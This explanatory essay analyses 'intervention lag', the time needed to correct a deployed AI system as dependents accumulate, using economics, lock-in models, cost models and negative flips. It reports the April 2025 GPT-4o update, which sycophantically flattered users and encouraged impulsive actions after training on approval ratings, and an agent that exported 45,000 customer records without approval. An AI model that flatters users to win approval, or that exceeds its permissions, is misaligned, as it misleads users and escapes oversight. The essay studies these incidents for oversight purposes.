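# Intervention lag in deployed AI systems: why a model or agent becomes harder to correct once others depend on it

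## What intervention lag is and how to measure it

Intervention lag is the delay between the moment a deployed AI system starts to misbehave and the moment a correction takes effect. All software has this delay. It matters for AI because other programs, organisations and individual users come to rely on a model behaving as it does now, and each of these *dependents* can make a correction slower to agree on and carry out. For example, a developer can delete a faulty model the same day if nobody uses it, but if a bank's document software and a few million daily users rely on the model, someone will want to know what the correction would break before the developer makes it.

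It is unclear how much dependence adds to the delay. More users also means more people who might notice a fault, so wide use could shorten one stage of the delay and lengthen another. Measuring the effect requires defining when the delay starts, when it ends and what happens in between. Writing on AI seems to have no established definition of intervention lag, so the one above is a working definition. Its stages draw a good deal on economics, where similar terms date from the 1940s.

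### The parts of a deployed system

A *model* is the trained network itself, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The term's meaning is not fully settled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found many definitions of "AI system" in laws and technical standards but few of "AI model", and those few often rely on the definition of a system.

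A model is deployed once people or programs use it for real work, and they use more than the model itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a safety assessment should often cover the whole arrangement: the model, the controller (the program that checks and executes the actions a model proposes), its memory, its tools and its credentials. An *agent* is a model that acts through such tools. It can run code, search a database or send an email, and the result of each step becomes input for the next.

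Developers set much of a model's behaviour in *post-training*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff first fine-tune a base model on a broad set of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The model's resulting behaviour depends on which signals staff use and how heavily they weight each one.

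The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. An engineer can rewrite it without retraining anything, so a new system prompt is a typical *patch*, a correction added on top of the model that leaves the cause of the problem in place. A *redesign* removes the cause by retraining the model or rebuilding the system around it. A *rollback* returns everyone to an earlier version.

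Some people use a model through an application. Companies more often connect their own software to it through an API, which takes a request from a program and returns the model's output, usually with nobody watching. An API customer may call a *pinned version*, a dated copy that stays the same when newer ones appear, or a general name, which lets the developer change the model behind it at any time. ChatGPT users had the second arrangement with GPT‑4o. OpenAI released five major updates under that name in roughly the first year after its launch.

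When a developer updates the model behind an existing name, a correction reaches everyone using that name at about the same time. If customers pin a version, the correction reaches each of them only when that customer switches or the developer withdraws the old version, so measuring the lag for a single fault can require a separate figure for each customer.

### Five stages

Intervention lag divides into detection, diagnosis, decision, execution and after-effects. Write $t_0$ for the moment the faulty behaviour first reaches users and $t_1$ to $t_5$ for the end of each stage. The total is then

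$$L = t_5 - t_0.$$

Detection ends when somebody who can raise the alarm recognises the behaviour as a fault. Its length depends heavily on how often anyone checks the system. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to assessing AI accidents, has assessors record how many hours a day an operator watches the system, or the time between check-ups if nobody watches regularly. Diagnosis ends when people know enough about the cause to choose a remedy. Decision ends when someone with the authority to choose a remedy does so.

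Execution ends when the corrected system is running for everyone who had the faulty one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that monitors chat messages for threats. When its operators decide to update it to detect a new pattern of threats, the update takes time to go live. The delay may have technical causes, such as testing and deployment cycles, or organisational ones, such as approvals. Until the update is live, the system misses threats that fit the new pattern.

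After-effects are effects of a fault that outlast its repair, such as wrong records in a customer's database, programs that somebody adjusted to suit the faulty behaviour, or advice that a user has already followed. A correction has fully taken effect only when these have stopped. Some never stop, and outsiders can seldom observe them, so it is practical to report the time up to the end of execution as one figure and describe the after-effects separately.

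The stages need not come in order. If a developer rolls back first and diagnoses afterwards, the five durations overlap and their sum overstates the total, so clock times are safer to record than durations. The exact lag matters less than how it compares with the speed at which the fault does damage. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls for only an order-of-magnitude estimate of that speed (minutes, hours or days).

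### The same problem in monetary policy

Economists met this problem when they asked how quickly a government can respond to a recession. In 1948 Milton Friedman split the delay into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Among later textbooks, LibreTexts' *Problems and Controversies of Monetary Policy* calls these the recognition, implementation and impact lags, while a course text from Achieving the Dream lists the central bank's deliberation separately as the decision lag. The recognition lag corresponds to detection and part of diagnosis, the implementation lag to execution, and the impact lag roughly to after-effects.

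A recession began in the United States in July 1990, but the members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee noticed a slowdown only in late October, according to LibreTexts. The first estimates of output for that summer quarter showed growth, and revised figures revealed the recession months later. The committee can act almost at once after it sees a problem, but LibreTexts estimates that the action then takes six months to two years to have an effect. Kugler (2025), in *Transmission of Monetary Policy*, a speech she gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve, cited studies that find the maximum effect after about one to two years. Someone who timed only the committee's vote would miss nearly the whole delay, as would a developer that reports only how long its rollback took.

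Much of that final wait comes from dependents. A 1997 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Implementation of Monetary Policy in Australia*, attributes it partly to firms that cannot cheaply change their existing buildings and machines, and partly to businesses that are unaffected at first and respond only when their suppliers and customers change what they do. The paper also shows how hard a lag is to measure. Even with more than fifteen years of quarterly data, two models that differed only in their treatment of expected inflation gave average lags of 6.4 and 5.8 quarters, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of 5.1 to 7.7 and 4.5 to 7.0. The public evidence on faults in AI models consists largely of single incident reports, so a claim about the "typical" intervention lag deserves at least as much suspicion as these estimates.

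Friedman also conjectured, on what he admitted was little evidence, that the policies governments can adopt fastest are the slowest to work. Public spending takes a long time to arrange but employs people immediately, whereas a central bank can buy bonds today but may wait a long time for the result. Something similar could hold for AI, where a developer might replace the model offered under a given name in a day, while those who depend on it need weeks to adjust. But a developer that kept the previous version of its model can restore it, whereas a central bank cannot restore last month's economy. This ability to restore an earlier version is the main reason to expect some AI corrections to be very fast.

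### Neighbouring measures

The nearest existing measure is "time-to-review-and-patch", proposed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI companies report it for agents they use internally. It is the sum of three delays: from an agent's action to an automated monitor's flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. They illustrate it with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that, for a total of less than three hours.

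That is an operator's reaction time during a single run. Killing a run stops one piece of work but leaves the model as it was, so the same behaviour can return in the next run. Intervention lag continues until the model or the system around it has changed. Both measures are poor guides to a crisis if they are taken in quiet times. Pistillo and colleagues illustrate this with a backlog. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to a pace of about 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks, though staff could presumably speed up in an emergency.

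Other work on agents also looks only at what happens during the run. *StepShield* (2026) defines an "Intervention Gap" as the average number of steps between an agent's first wrong step and its detection, which leaves out everything that happens after detection. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) places 60 of 695 cases in a category for failures that become visible when there is no real chance left to stop them. In one, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. The export needed no approval, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left, so a faster reaction could not have stopped it. Intervention lag instead concerns how soon the firm changed the agent's permissions afterward.

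Intervention lag requires a particular fault and a particular correction, whereas two similar-sounding terms describe how institutions keep up with AI in general. Sienicki and Sienicki use "control lag" for the situation in which consequential changes to deployed systems come faster than anyone can assess them and respond ($\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$). Control lag starts with a change, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* uses "accountability lag" for the widening gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern that action. It suggests testing for this gap by asking who would review the additional decisions, and who could stop the system, if its use grew a hundredfold. An organisation can fail that test even if its model works perfectly.

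*Technical debt* and *vendor lock-in*, both terms from ordinary software practice, can lengthen intervention lag but are distinct from it. Technical debt is the extra work that past shortcuts create for whoever next changes a system. Lock-in is what a customer would have to spend to switch suppliers. A locked-in customer still has a short lag if the supplier repairs faults overnight.

### Time and cost

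*Correction cost* is the work and harm that a correction causes for the developer, the dependents and the users, including engineering hours, broken software and lost trust. It is separate from how long the correction takes. An operator can take one minute to switch off a model that schedules a warehouse's work, and the warehouse may then stand still for a day. A slight bias in a film recommender might wait six months for the next scheduled retraining, which then removes it with little extra work or disruption.

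*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls part of this "correctability". It is high when operators can turn the AI off without disrupting the system around it, or when a backup can take over quickly. It is low when the system needs the AI to function and nothing can replace it. Low correctability tends to lengthen the decision stage, because people hesitate to order a disruptive shutdown, but it does not by itself make the shutdown slow. Correctability and lag therefore need to be measured separately. If a developer takes three weeks to act, the delay may reflect a disruptive correction or an inattentive developer, and telling these apart requires a separate estimate of the disruption.

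### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published enough about one faulty update to follow it through every stage. In April 2025 the company changed GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The sycophancy came from post-training. The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People sometimes reward agreement, so a model trained on their ratings will drift towards agreeing with them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributed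 the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Before launch, OpenAI put the new version through its usual checks. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

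The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal used in training. A model that has learned to win approval will score well on a measure of approval, so the result, like the output figures of 1990, was misleading when someone needed it.

OpenAI gives days and almost no clock times, so most stages have only rough lengths.

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
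| Detection | Rollout begins, Thursday 24 April | Fault clear to OpenAI, Sunday 27 April | About 3 days |
| Decision and execution of the patch | Sunday 27 April | New system prompt, late that night | Less than a day |
| Decision to roll back | Sunday 27 April | Rollback begins, Monday 28 April | Less than 2 days |
| Execution of the rollback | Monday 28 April | About Tuesday 29 April | About 24 hours |
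| Diagnosis | Sunday 27 April | Provisional account, Friday 2 May | About 5 days, unfinished |
| After-effects | From the first conversations | Unknown | Unknown |

The case therefore has more than one intervention lag. The lag was three to four days up to the patch, which removed much of the harm but not the cause, and four to six days up to the end of the rollback. A redesign took longer, because OpenAI was still testing new fixes and revising how it used feedback after the rollback. Diagnosis finished last among the stages with a date, but this did no damage because OpenAI only needed to know that the old version had been better to return to it.

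Detection took more than half of the time to the end of the rollback, even though the table counts only from the Friday, when the rollout reached all users. Participants in the A/B tests had met the faulty model earlier, on dates that OpenAI does not give, so counting from then would make the lag longer. The date of detection is also less clear because expert testers had noticed something before launch. In a sense, they had already detected the fault and the company discounted it. The table dates detection from the point at which OpenAI treated the behaviour as a fault, since no correction could begin before that.

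Execution took a full day even though the previous version was ready to use. OpenAI says it went slowly to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. By its own count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. As for after-effects, neither account includes an estimate of how many users acted on what the model told them over those days.

The correction took four to six days under close to the best conditions a correction can have. The faulty version was only days old when OpenAI replaced it, so hardly anyone could have built software or habits around its particular behaviour, and the rollback restored the model people had been using the week before. David Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it, barely had time to apply. By contrast, when OpenAI later removed GPT‑4o itself, people had known that model for far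 longer.

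## The argument that correction gets harder as dependence grows

David Collingridge set out his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to prevent a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and that this seldom happens. Early on, they can change it easily but cannot know what it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow".

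*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), a philosopher's critique of Collingridge's book, retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these effects but found the car very hard to change. Collingridge argues that this happens because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others.

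Expense is only part of what makes a technology hard to change. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users grow accustomed to a technology, build social practices around it and resist losing them. It also objects that the dilemma identifies a timing problem without explaining why the knowledge comes late. That objection seems fair, and the dilemma's claim that change becomes harder later has a similar gap. "Interdependence" explains why change is difficult, but not how much each extra user adds to the difficulty, or whether the harm of leaving the technology unchanged grows faster.

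### Collingridge's own remedy

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of Collingridge's work, much of which concerns what to do about it. Collingridge had no faith in better forecasting. He thought people choose new technologies without knowing what could happen, so they should aim to limit the damage from their mistakes.

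He defined a decision as easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage, which they can undo quickly and cheaply. He regarded "choose systems that are easy to control" and "keep your options open" as the same advice. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision "control cost", which is close to correction cost. If nobody can estimate control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less is lost when they turn out badly.

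Collingridge later listed the characteristics of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and reliance on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the space shuttle. A large AI model is inflexible in this sense when correcting it means building a new one, which takes months and a great deal of specialised computing. Going back to an earlier model can be much faster, as when OpenAI restored the old GPT‑4o in about a day.

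Croy's main objection is that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can estimate the cost early on. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could work out what monitoring it would cost or how much damage it would do. A developer can't spend its whole budget on catching errors, and the rule "choose the most correctable path" gives it no way to decide how much to spend. The errors might also turn out to be trivial. Croy concludes that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development should be correctable, and that consequences can be more or less predictable. People could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908.

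This is a good objection to correctability as a universal rule, but it has less force against the cheaper precautions available for AI. Keeping the last version of a model ready to run costs little compared with training a new one, and developers have seen enough faulty releases to know they will sometimes need it.

The dilemma also appears in arguments for acting before there is proof of harm. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses it to answer the objection that recommender systems, which choose what people see online, have not caused society to collapse. By the time the consequences are undeniable, it argues, the technology is entrenched, and the lack of a catastrophe so far may only reflect how limited current systems are. This shows that waiting can do harm, but so can changing course over a mistaken fear, and the dilemma can't settle which harm is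 greater. Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma was inescapable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out in its case for regulation that adapts to new evidence.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

Economics has a more exact account of how a technology becomes hard to dislodge. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them.

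Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Under *increasing returns*, each adoption also makes a technology more attractive to whoever comes next. Write $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of adopters so far. As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets it out, a customer of the type that prefers B gets $a_S + s\,n_A$ from choosing A and $b_S + s\,n_B$ from choosing B, so this customer switches to A once

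$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

From then on, both types choose A, so its lead can only grow and the market is locked in. If more of the early adopters had happened to prefer B, the market could have locked in to B, even if B was the worse technology in the long run.

Suppose people who prefer B value it 10 points above A, and each existing adopter of a technology adds half a point to its value. They switch to A once it has over 20 more adopters than B. At a lead of 21, a one-point subsidy would win them back. After another 100 people adopt A, the subsidy would have to exceed 50 points. The subsidy needed to reverse the outcome therefore grows with every adoption of A, and the argument about AI relies on this pattern.

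Arthur's model only partly fits the correction of AI systems, however. It concerns a choice between rivals, whereas a correction usually keeps the same product and changes its behaviour. Its customers also choose once and keep the variant they bought, so later improvements reach only later customers. That describes a pinned version fairly well, but a developer can improve a hosted model for everyone who already uses it. Some of the returns in Arthur's model also come from users benefiting directly from each other. The economic history article *path dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits when more of its connecting railways use the same track gauge. A bank that uses a model in its document software probably gains much less when another bank chooses the same model.

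Lock-in is not certain even in Arthur's model. Arthur (1983) noted in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption run out.

People sometimes adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and the machinery around the technology have adapted to it. Arthur called this case the most common in the real world, although none of his formal models quite fits it. It is also the closest parallel to a faulty AI model. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard to stop his typewriter's keys from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. Nearly all keyboards still have that layout, even though they no longer have the parts that jammed.

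### The argument for AI, in premises

Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some faults in a model show only once people use it.
2. Dependents accumulate for as long as the model is in use.
3. Each dependent adds to the correction cost.
4. A higher correction cost delays or deters whoever must decide on the correction.
5. So the longer a model has been in use when a fault comes to light, the longer its correction will take.

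*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) makes the fullest case for these premises. It sets out how developers should respond when a model already in use proves dangerous, and it gives several reasons to accept premise 1. A general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to test them all, and some failures arise only when it interacts with other systems or with attackers. Some harms take time to build up. Models also gain abilities after release, when people find better ways to prompt them or connect them to new tools. A model can therefore become dangerous long after its launch, when many other products already contain it.

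Premise 2 is true of any model that is gaining customers, though a model that loses customers loses dependents too. Premise 3 holds for some dependents much more than others. A person who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe makes the chatbot almost no harder to correct, but software that relies on a model's output can make correction much harder. *Fixes That Fail* shows that improving one machine-learning model can worsen the models that use its output, even after engineers retrain those models. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if a system runs part of a hospital or a payment network, its operator can have every legal and technical power to stop it and still be under heavy pressure to keep it running.

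For premise 4, O'Brien and colleagues list what a company risks by restricting or pulling a model. It loses income during the outage, and its reputation suffers when customers' applications break. Customers may move to a less careful competitor, and they may sue if the contract didn't allow for the interruption. A contract that guarantees minimum uptime can even push a company to put a dangerous model back into service. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dependency problem to worsen as more people use the models and use them for more sensitive work. If it does, customers, shareholders and possibly regulators may press developers not to restrict or pull a model.

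### Tay and Galactica

O'Brien and colleagues support this argument with two examples. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, within three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. Companies may be less willing to withdraw a model that many other products contain.

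The two cases fit that worry but do little to confirm it. Both are fast withdrawals of systems with few dependents, and there is no slow withdrawal of an entrenched system for comparison. The faults were also easy to see, which would have sped up the response in any case. Galactica stayed up more than four times as long as Tay although neither had many dependents, so other factors clearly affect the delay. OpenAI's correction of GPT‑4o, which had far more users, took only a few days longer than Galactica's withdrawal. If dependence slows correction, the number of users must be a poor measure of dependence.

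### What a small cost model shows

Premise 4 has a weakness. It accounts for the burden of making a correction but not the benefit, which also grows with dependence because a fault in a widely used model does more harm.

Suppose that fixing a fault costs a fixed amount $F$ for the engineering, plus $c$ for each of $n$ dependents. If nobody fixes it, it does harm $h$ to each dependent every week for $T$ weeks, until the model is due for replacement anyway. The fix pays if

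$$F + cn < hnT, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad n\,(hT - c) > F.$$

With $F = 100$, $h = 0.2$ and $T = 40$, the fault does 8 units of harm to each dependent if left alone. The unit is arbitrary and the figures are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Dependents | Harm avoided | Cost of fix if $c = 5$ | Cost of fix if $c = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 200 | 280 |
| 50 | 400 | 350 | 550 |
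| 200 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 1,900 |

With $c = 5$, the fix becomes worth making at 34 dependents, so it is justified for 50 but not for 20. A sensible developer therefore leaves the fault alone for 40 weeks when there are few dependents and acts at once when there are many, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts. The fixed cost is the same however many people benefit, so more dependents alone strengthen the case for correction.

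The result changes if each dependent is more deeply tied to the model. At $c = 9$, adjusting to the fix burdens a dependent more than the fault does, so the fix isn't worthwhile for any number of dependents. O'Brien and colleagues' two reasons for expecting worse therefore have different effects. More users means a higher $n$, which by itself is no obstacle. More sensitive uses can raise $c$, which makes a fix harder to justify unless the fault also does correspondingly more harm in those uses. It often will, since an error in a hospital's records matters more than one in a film recommendation. More sensitive uses are an obstacle only if $c$ rises faster than $hT$.

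### The missing premises

Either of two changes would repair the argument. The first is to assume that the cost per dependent, $c$, rises with time. Suppose $c$ starts at 5 and grows by 0.1 a week as customers build more around the model, and that whenever the developer considers a fix, it counts the benefit over the next 40 weeks. With 50 dependents, the benefit exceeds the cost at first, but after ten weeks both are 400. After 30 weeks $c$ reaches 8, and from then on the benefit doesn't exceed the cost for any number of dependents.

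One reason to expect such a rise is that people who delegate a task may lose the knowledge and resources to do it without the system, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, and that loss would deepen with each year of use. But the rise isn't automatic. They also name safeguards that keep $c$ down: independent fallback systems, staff who retain their expertise, and tested transition procedures. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers require their customers to have fallbacks, especially in critical infrastructure. This applies Collingridge's remedy to those who depend on the system, lowering $c$ before anyone knows what the fault will be.

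The other way to repair the argument is to add that whoever decides on the fix bears its costs but not all of the harm from the fault. With 50 dependents and $c = 5$, the fix costs 350 and prevents harm of 400. If the developer bears the whole cost but only a quarter of the harm, it does nothing, because the fix would cost it 350 and spare it only 100. It would act only if it bore at least seven-eighths of the harm. Extra dependents don't make a fix more likely here either, since each one adds 5 to the developer's costs and only 2 to the harm it bears.

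Collingridge described a version of this mistake among energy planners, which he called the hedging circle. They forecast generous growth in demand and judged the harm of a wrong forecast by the demand they would fail to meet. They built plenty of capacity, consumers adjusted to the supply, and the forecast came true. Similarly, a developer that counts every hour of an outage but not the harm a fault does gradually will tend to leave its model alone.

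This premise may not fit AI companies well, because they don't bear the whole cost of a fix either. Customers do much of the work of adapting their own software. If the developer bears only 1 of the 5 units of cost per dependent and still feels a quarter of the harm, the fix becomes worthwhile for the developer once there are more than 100 dependents. The premise is most plausible when customers can easily leave over a disruption and the fault mainly hurts people who are not customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest changing companies' incentives directly, for instance through a mutual fund, like those shipowners use, that would cover part of a company's loss when it has to withdraw a model.

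The two repairs also lead to different judgements about a long lag. If $c$ has risen too far, leaving the fault in place may now be the best choice, and the mistake was letting $c$ rise. If the lag persists only because the developer doesn't bear the harm, everyone as a group would be better off with the fix, and the delay itself is the mistake.

### Wide use speeds detection

One objection to the whole argument is that more users will find a fault sooner. Suppose a user takes 100 weeks on average to notice and report a fault, and users notice it independently. With 20 users, the first report arrives after about five weeks on average, and with 50, after about two. For a small service, earlier detection could easily outweigh a slower decision.

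But the gain shrinks quickly. Going from 1,000 dependents to 2,000 brings the first report forward by less than half a day, while the work of adjusting doubles. Dependents may also all miss the same fault, as when users in OpenAI's trials seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. When software consumes the output, there may be nobody to notice a fault. In a hypothetical emergency shutdown described by O'Brien and colleagues, people directly see only about a tenth of the model's faulty answers, and other programs receive the rest.

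Someone also has to read the reports, and O'Brien and colleagues expect monitoring teams to struggle with the amount of data a popular model generates. Stanford Law School uses the term "accountability elasticity" for how much an institution's capacity to correct its decisions grows as it uses a system more. Where it is low, the first report may arrive early but not be handled promptly. The objection is strong for obvious faults like Tay's, but much weaker for harms that build up slowly or that no single user can see.

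Arthur's work suggests a related objection, that wide use improves a technology. He cites supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of them in flight. A developer with many customers learns more about its model's faults and can probably diagnose the next one faster. In Arthur's model, though, the same learning keeps rivals from catching up with the leading technology, so learning from use can make small repairs easier while making replacement harder.

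### A hosted model changes for everyone at once

The stronger objection is that AI is unlike cars and keyboards because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for all users at once, whereas a carmaker that discovers a defect has to reach every owner. Entrenchment in Collingridge's sense would then hardly slow the correction.

This is largely right for execution if the developer keeps control of the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their plan because developers mostly can't enforce restrictions on them, and they warn that business partners with their own copies must be bound by contract to follow the developer's decisions. A central change also doesn't reach pinned versions.

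Central control also doesn't reduce the work that each dependent has to do, because the developer can't rewrite the software that its customers built around the old model. In the cost model, central control can lower $F$, but $c$ stays the same, or rises because every dependent faces the change on the same day with no time to prepare. A developer that knows this has reason to hesitate over a switch it could make in minutes. This difficulty shows in two of O'Brien and colleagues' three scenarios, where the company's first restriction exempts essential customers, such as emergency services. In one of those two, the exempted customers keep receiving faulty answers until the company shuts the model down completely.

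## How other software comes to rely on a model's behaviour

Developers who build on a model may have to adapt their software after the model is corrected, even if the new version is more accurate, because they tuned that software to the old version's behaviour, including its mistakes and usual formatting.

### Weak boundaries

In ordinary software, an interface limits how far a change can spread by specifying what a component accepts and returns. For example, the author of a sorting function can rewrite it from scratch, and other programs will keep working as long as it still returns the same items in order. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, explains why this protection is weak in machine learning. Engineers use a learned model where they can't write down the desired behaviour as rules, so they can't fully specify that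 behaviour in an interface either.

The behaviours within a model also depend on one another. If a model makes predictions from inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$ and the typical values of $x_1$ change, retraining the model may change the weight on every other input as well. Adding an input, removing one or adjusting a training setting can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this *entanglement*, or "changing anything changes everything". A developer therefore can't count on correcting one behaviour without affecting others. In the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, several changes that had each looked beneficial produced sycophancy when combined.

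Because of entanglement, improving one model can make the whole system worse. Some systems average the outputs of several models, which works well when the models make mistakes on different cases. If engineers improve one model but its remaining mistakes now fall on the same cases as the others', the average can become less accurate.

Other programs come to depend on a model by using its output. Suppose a model writes its predictions to a shared log, and an engineer on another team feeds that log into a different system because it is the most convenient signal available. That system is now an *undeclared consumer*, meaning it uses the model's output without the model's owner knowing. The owner can't test changes against a system they don't know about, so any change to the model, including a correction, becomes riskier.

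Another system may depend on the very fault that a model's owner wants to fix. Sculley and colleagues describe a second model that has learned to fit a miscalibrated signal, meaning one whose values are systematically off. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives a score of 20% to payments that turn out to be fraudulent 10% of the time. Another team trains its own model on these scores, and that model in effect learns to halve them. When the fraud team corrects the scores, the second model still halves them, so it now treats a 10% risk as 5%, even though nobody has changed it. Engineers sometimes create this kind of dependence on purpose, by training a second model to correct the first.

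In software engineering, Hyrum's law holds that once an interface has enough users, every observable behaviour will have someone relying on it, whatever the documentation promises. Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?* attributes the law to Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google. If each customer has a one in 1,000 chance of relying on some quirk of a model, the chance that anybody relies on it is about 1% with ten customers and over 99% with 5,000. A developer with many customers should therefore expect almost any correction to break something for somebody, though the breakage may be small compared with the harm the fault causes.

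### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip this way:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong}}{\text{all cases}}.$$

Some later work instead divides by the number of cases that the old version got right, which gives a higher figure for the same update (Sheng and Lu, 2026, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*).

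Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 cases from 90% to 93% by correcting 70 of its 100 errors while introducing 40 new ones. The negative flip rate is 4.0%, or 4.4% by Sheng and Lu's definition. Suppose also that engineers had built a program that relies on the model and catches 80 of the 100 old errors, perhaps with rules for inputs that the model often got wrong. After the update, the program catches the same share of the 30 remaining old errors, or 24, but none of the 40 new ones, so the number of errors it misses rises from 20 to 46.

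| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 930 |
| Model wrong, dependent catches it | 80 | 24 |
| Model wrong, dependent misses it | 20 | 46 |
| Dependent's success | 98.0% | 95.4% |

The model makes 30% fewer errors, yet the dependent fails more than twice as often. Write $f$ for the number of negative flips, $g$ for the number of old errors corrected and $q$ for the share of old errors that the dependent catches. The update makes the dependent worse off when

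$$f > (1-q)\,g.$$

A dependent that catches nothing ($q = 0$) loses only when flips outnumber gains, which is also when the model's accuracy falls. At $q = 0.8$, however, 15 flips are enough to outweigh 70 gains. Improving a model therefore most easily harms the dependents that have put the most work into handling its errors.

The harm can be temporary. If the dependent's engineers learn to catch 80% of the new version's 70 errors, success rises to 98.6%, better than before the update. Until they do, the correction continues to harm the dependent, even though the developer may already consider it finished. The example also optimistically assumes that the 30 surviving errors look the same as before. If the new version gives different wrong answers in those cases, the old rules may miss them too.

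### How often versions disagree

Negative flips, where a new model gets wrong what the old one got right, can occur without a deliberate change to the model. Yan and colleagues, then at Amazon, compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a far more accurate network caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

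Language models show the same effect. In *MUSCLE*, a 2024 study from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues adapted open models to particular tasks, then repeated the adaptation on the next version of each model. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of cases flipped from right to wrong. Such flips were generally more common when the two versions were close in accuracy. This matters for corrections because removing one fault may barely change a model's average score. Lightly adjusting an existing model could flip fewer cases than changing the base model, but Yan and colleagues still found flips when they started the new model from the old one's weights.

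Yan and colleagues say that companies seldom update their image models, despite steady improvements in research, because an update risks breaking later processing. This supports the claim that dependence delays change, but it is the judgement of people in the industry, not a measurement of delay.

### Training a new version to agree with the old one

Developers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues' method, *focal distillation*, penalises the new model for giving different outputs from the old one, and applies six times the penalty on images that the old model classified correctly. When they retrained the same small network, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% but raised the error rate from 30.3% to 30.5%. Putting much more weight on the old model's correct answers raised flips to 6.9% and errors to 33.6%. Combining 16 networks into one system for each version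 reduced flips further, to 1.7%, with fewer errors, but running 16 networks for every image takes too much computation for most large services.

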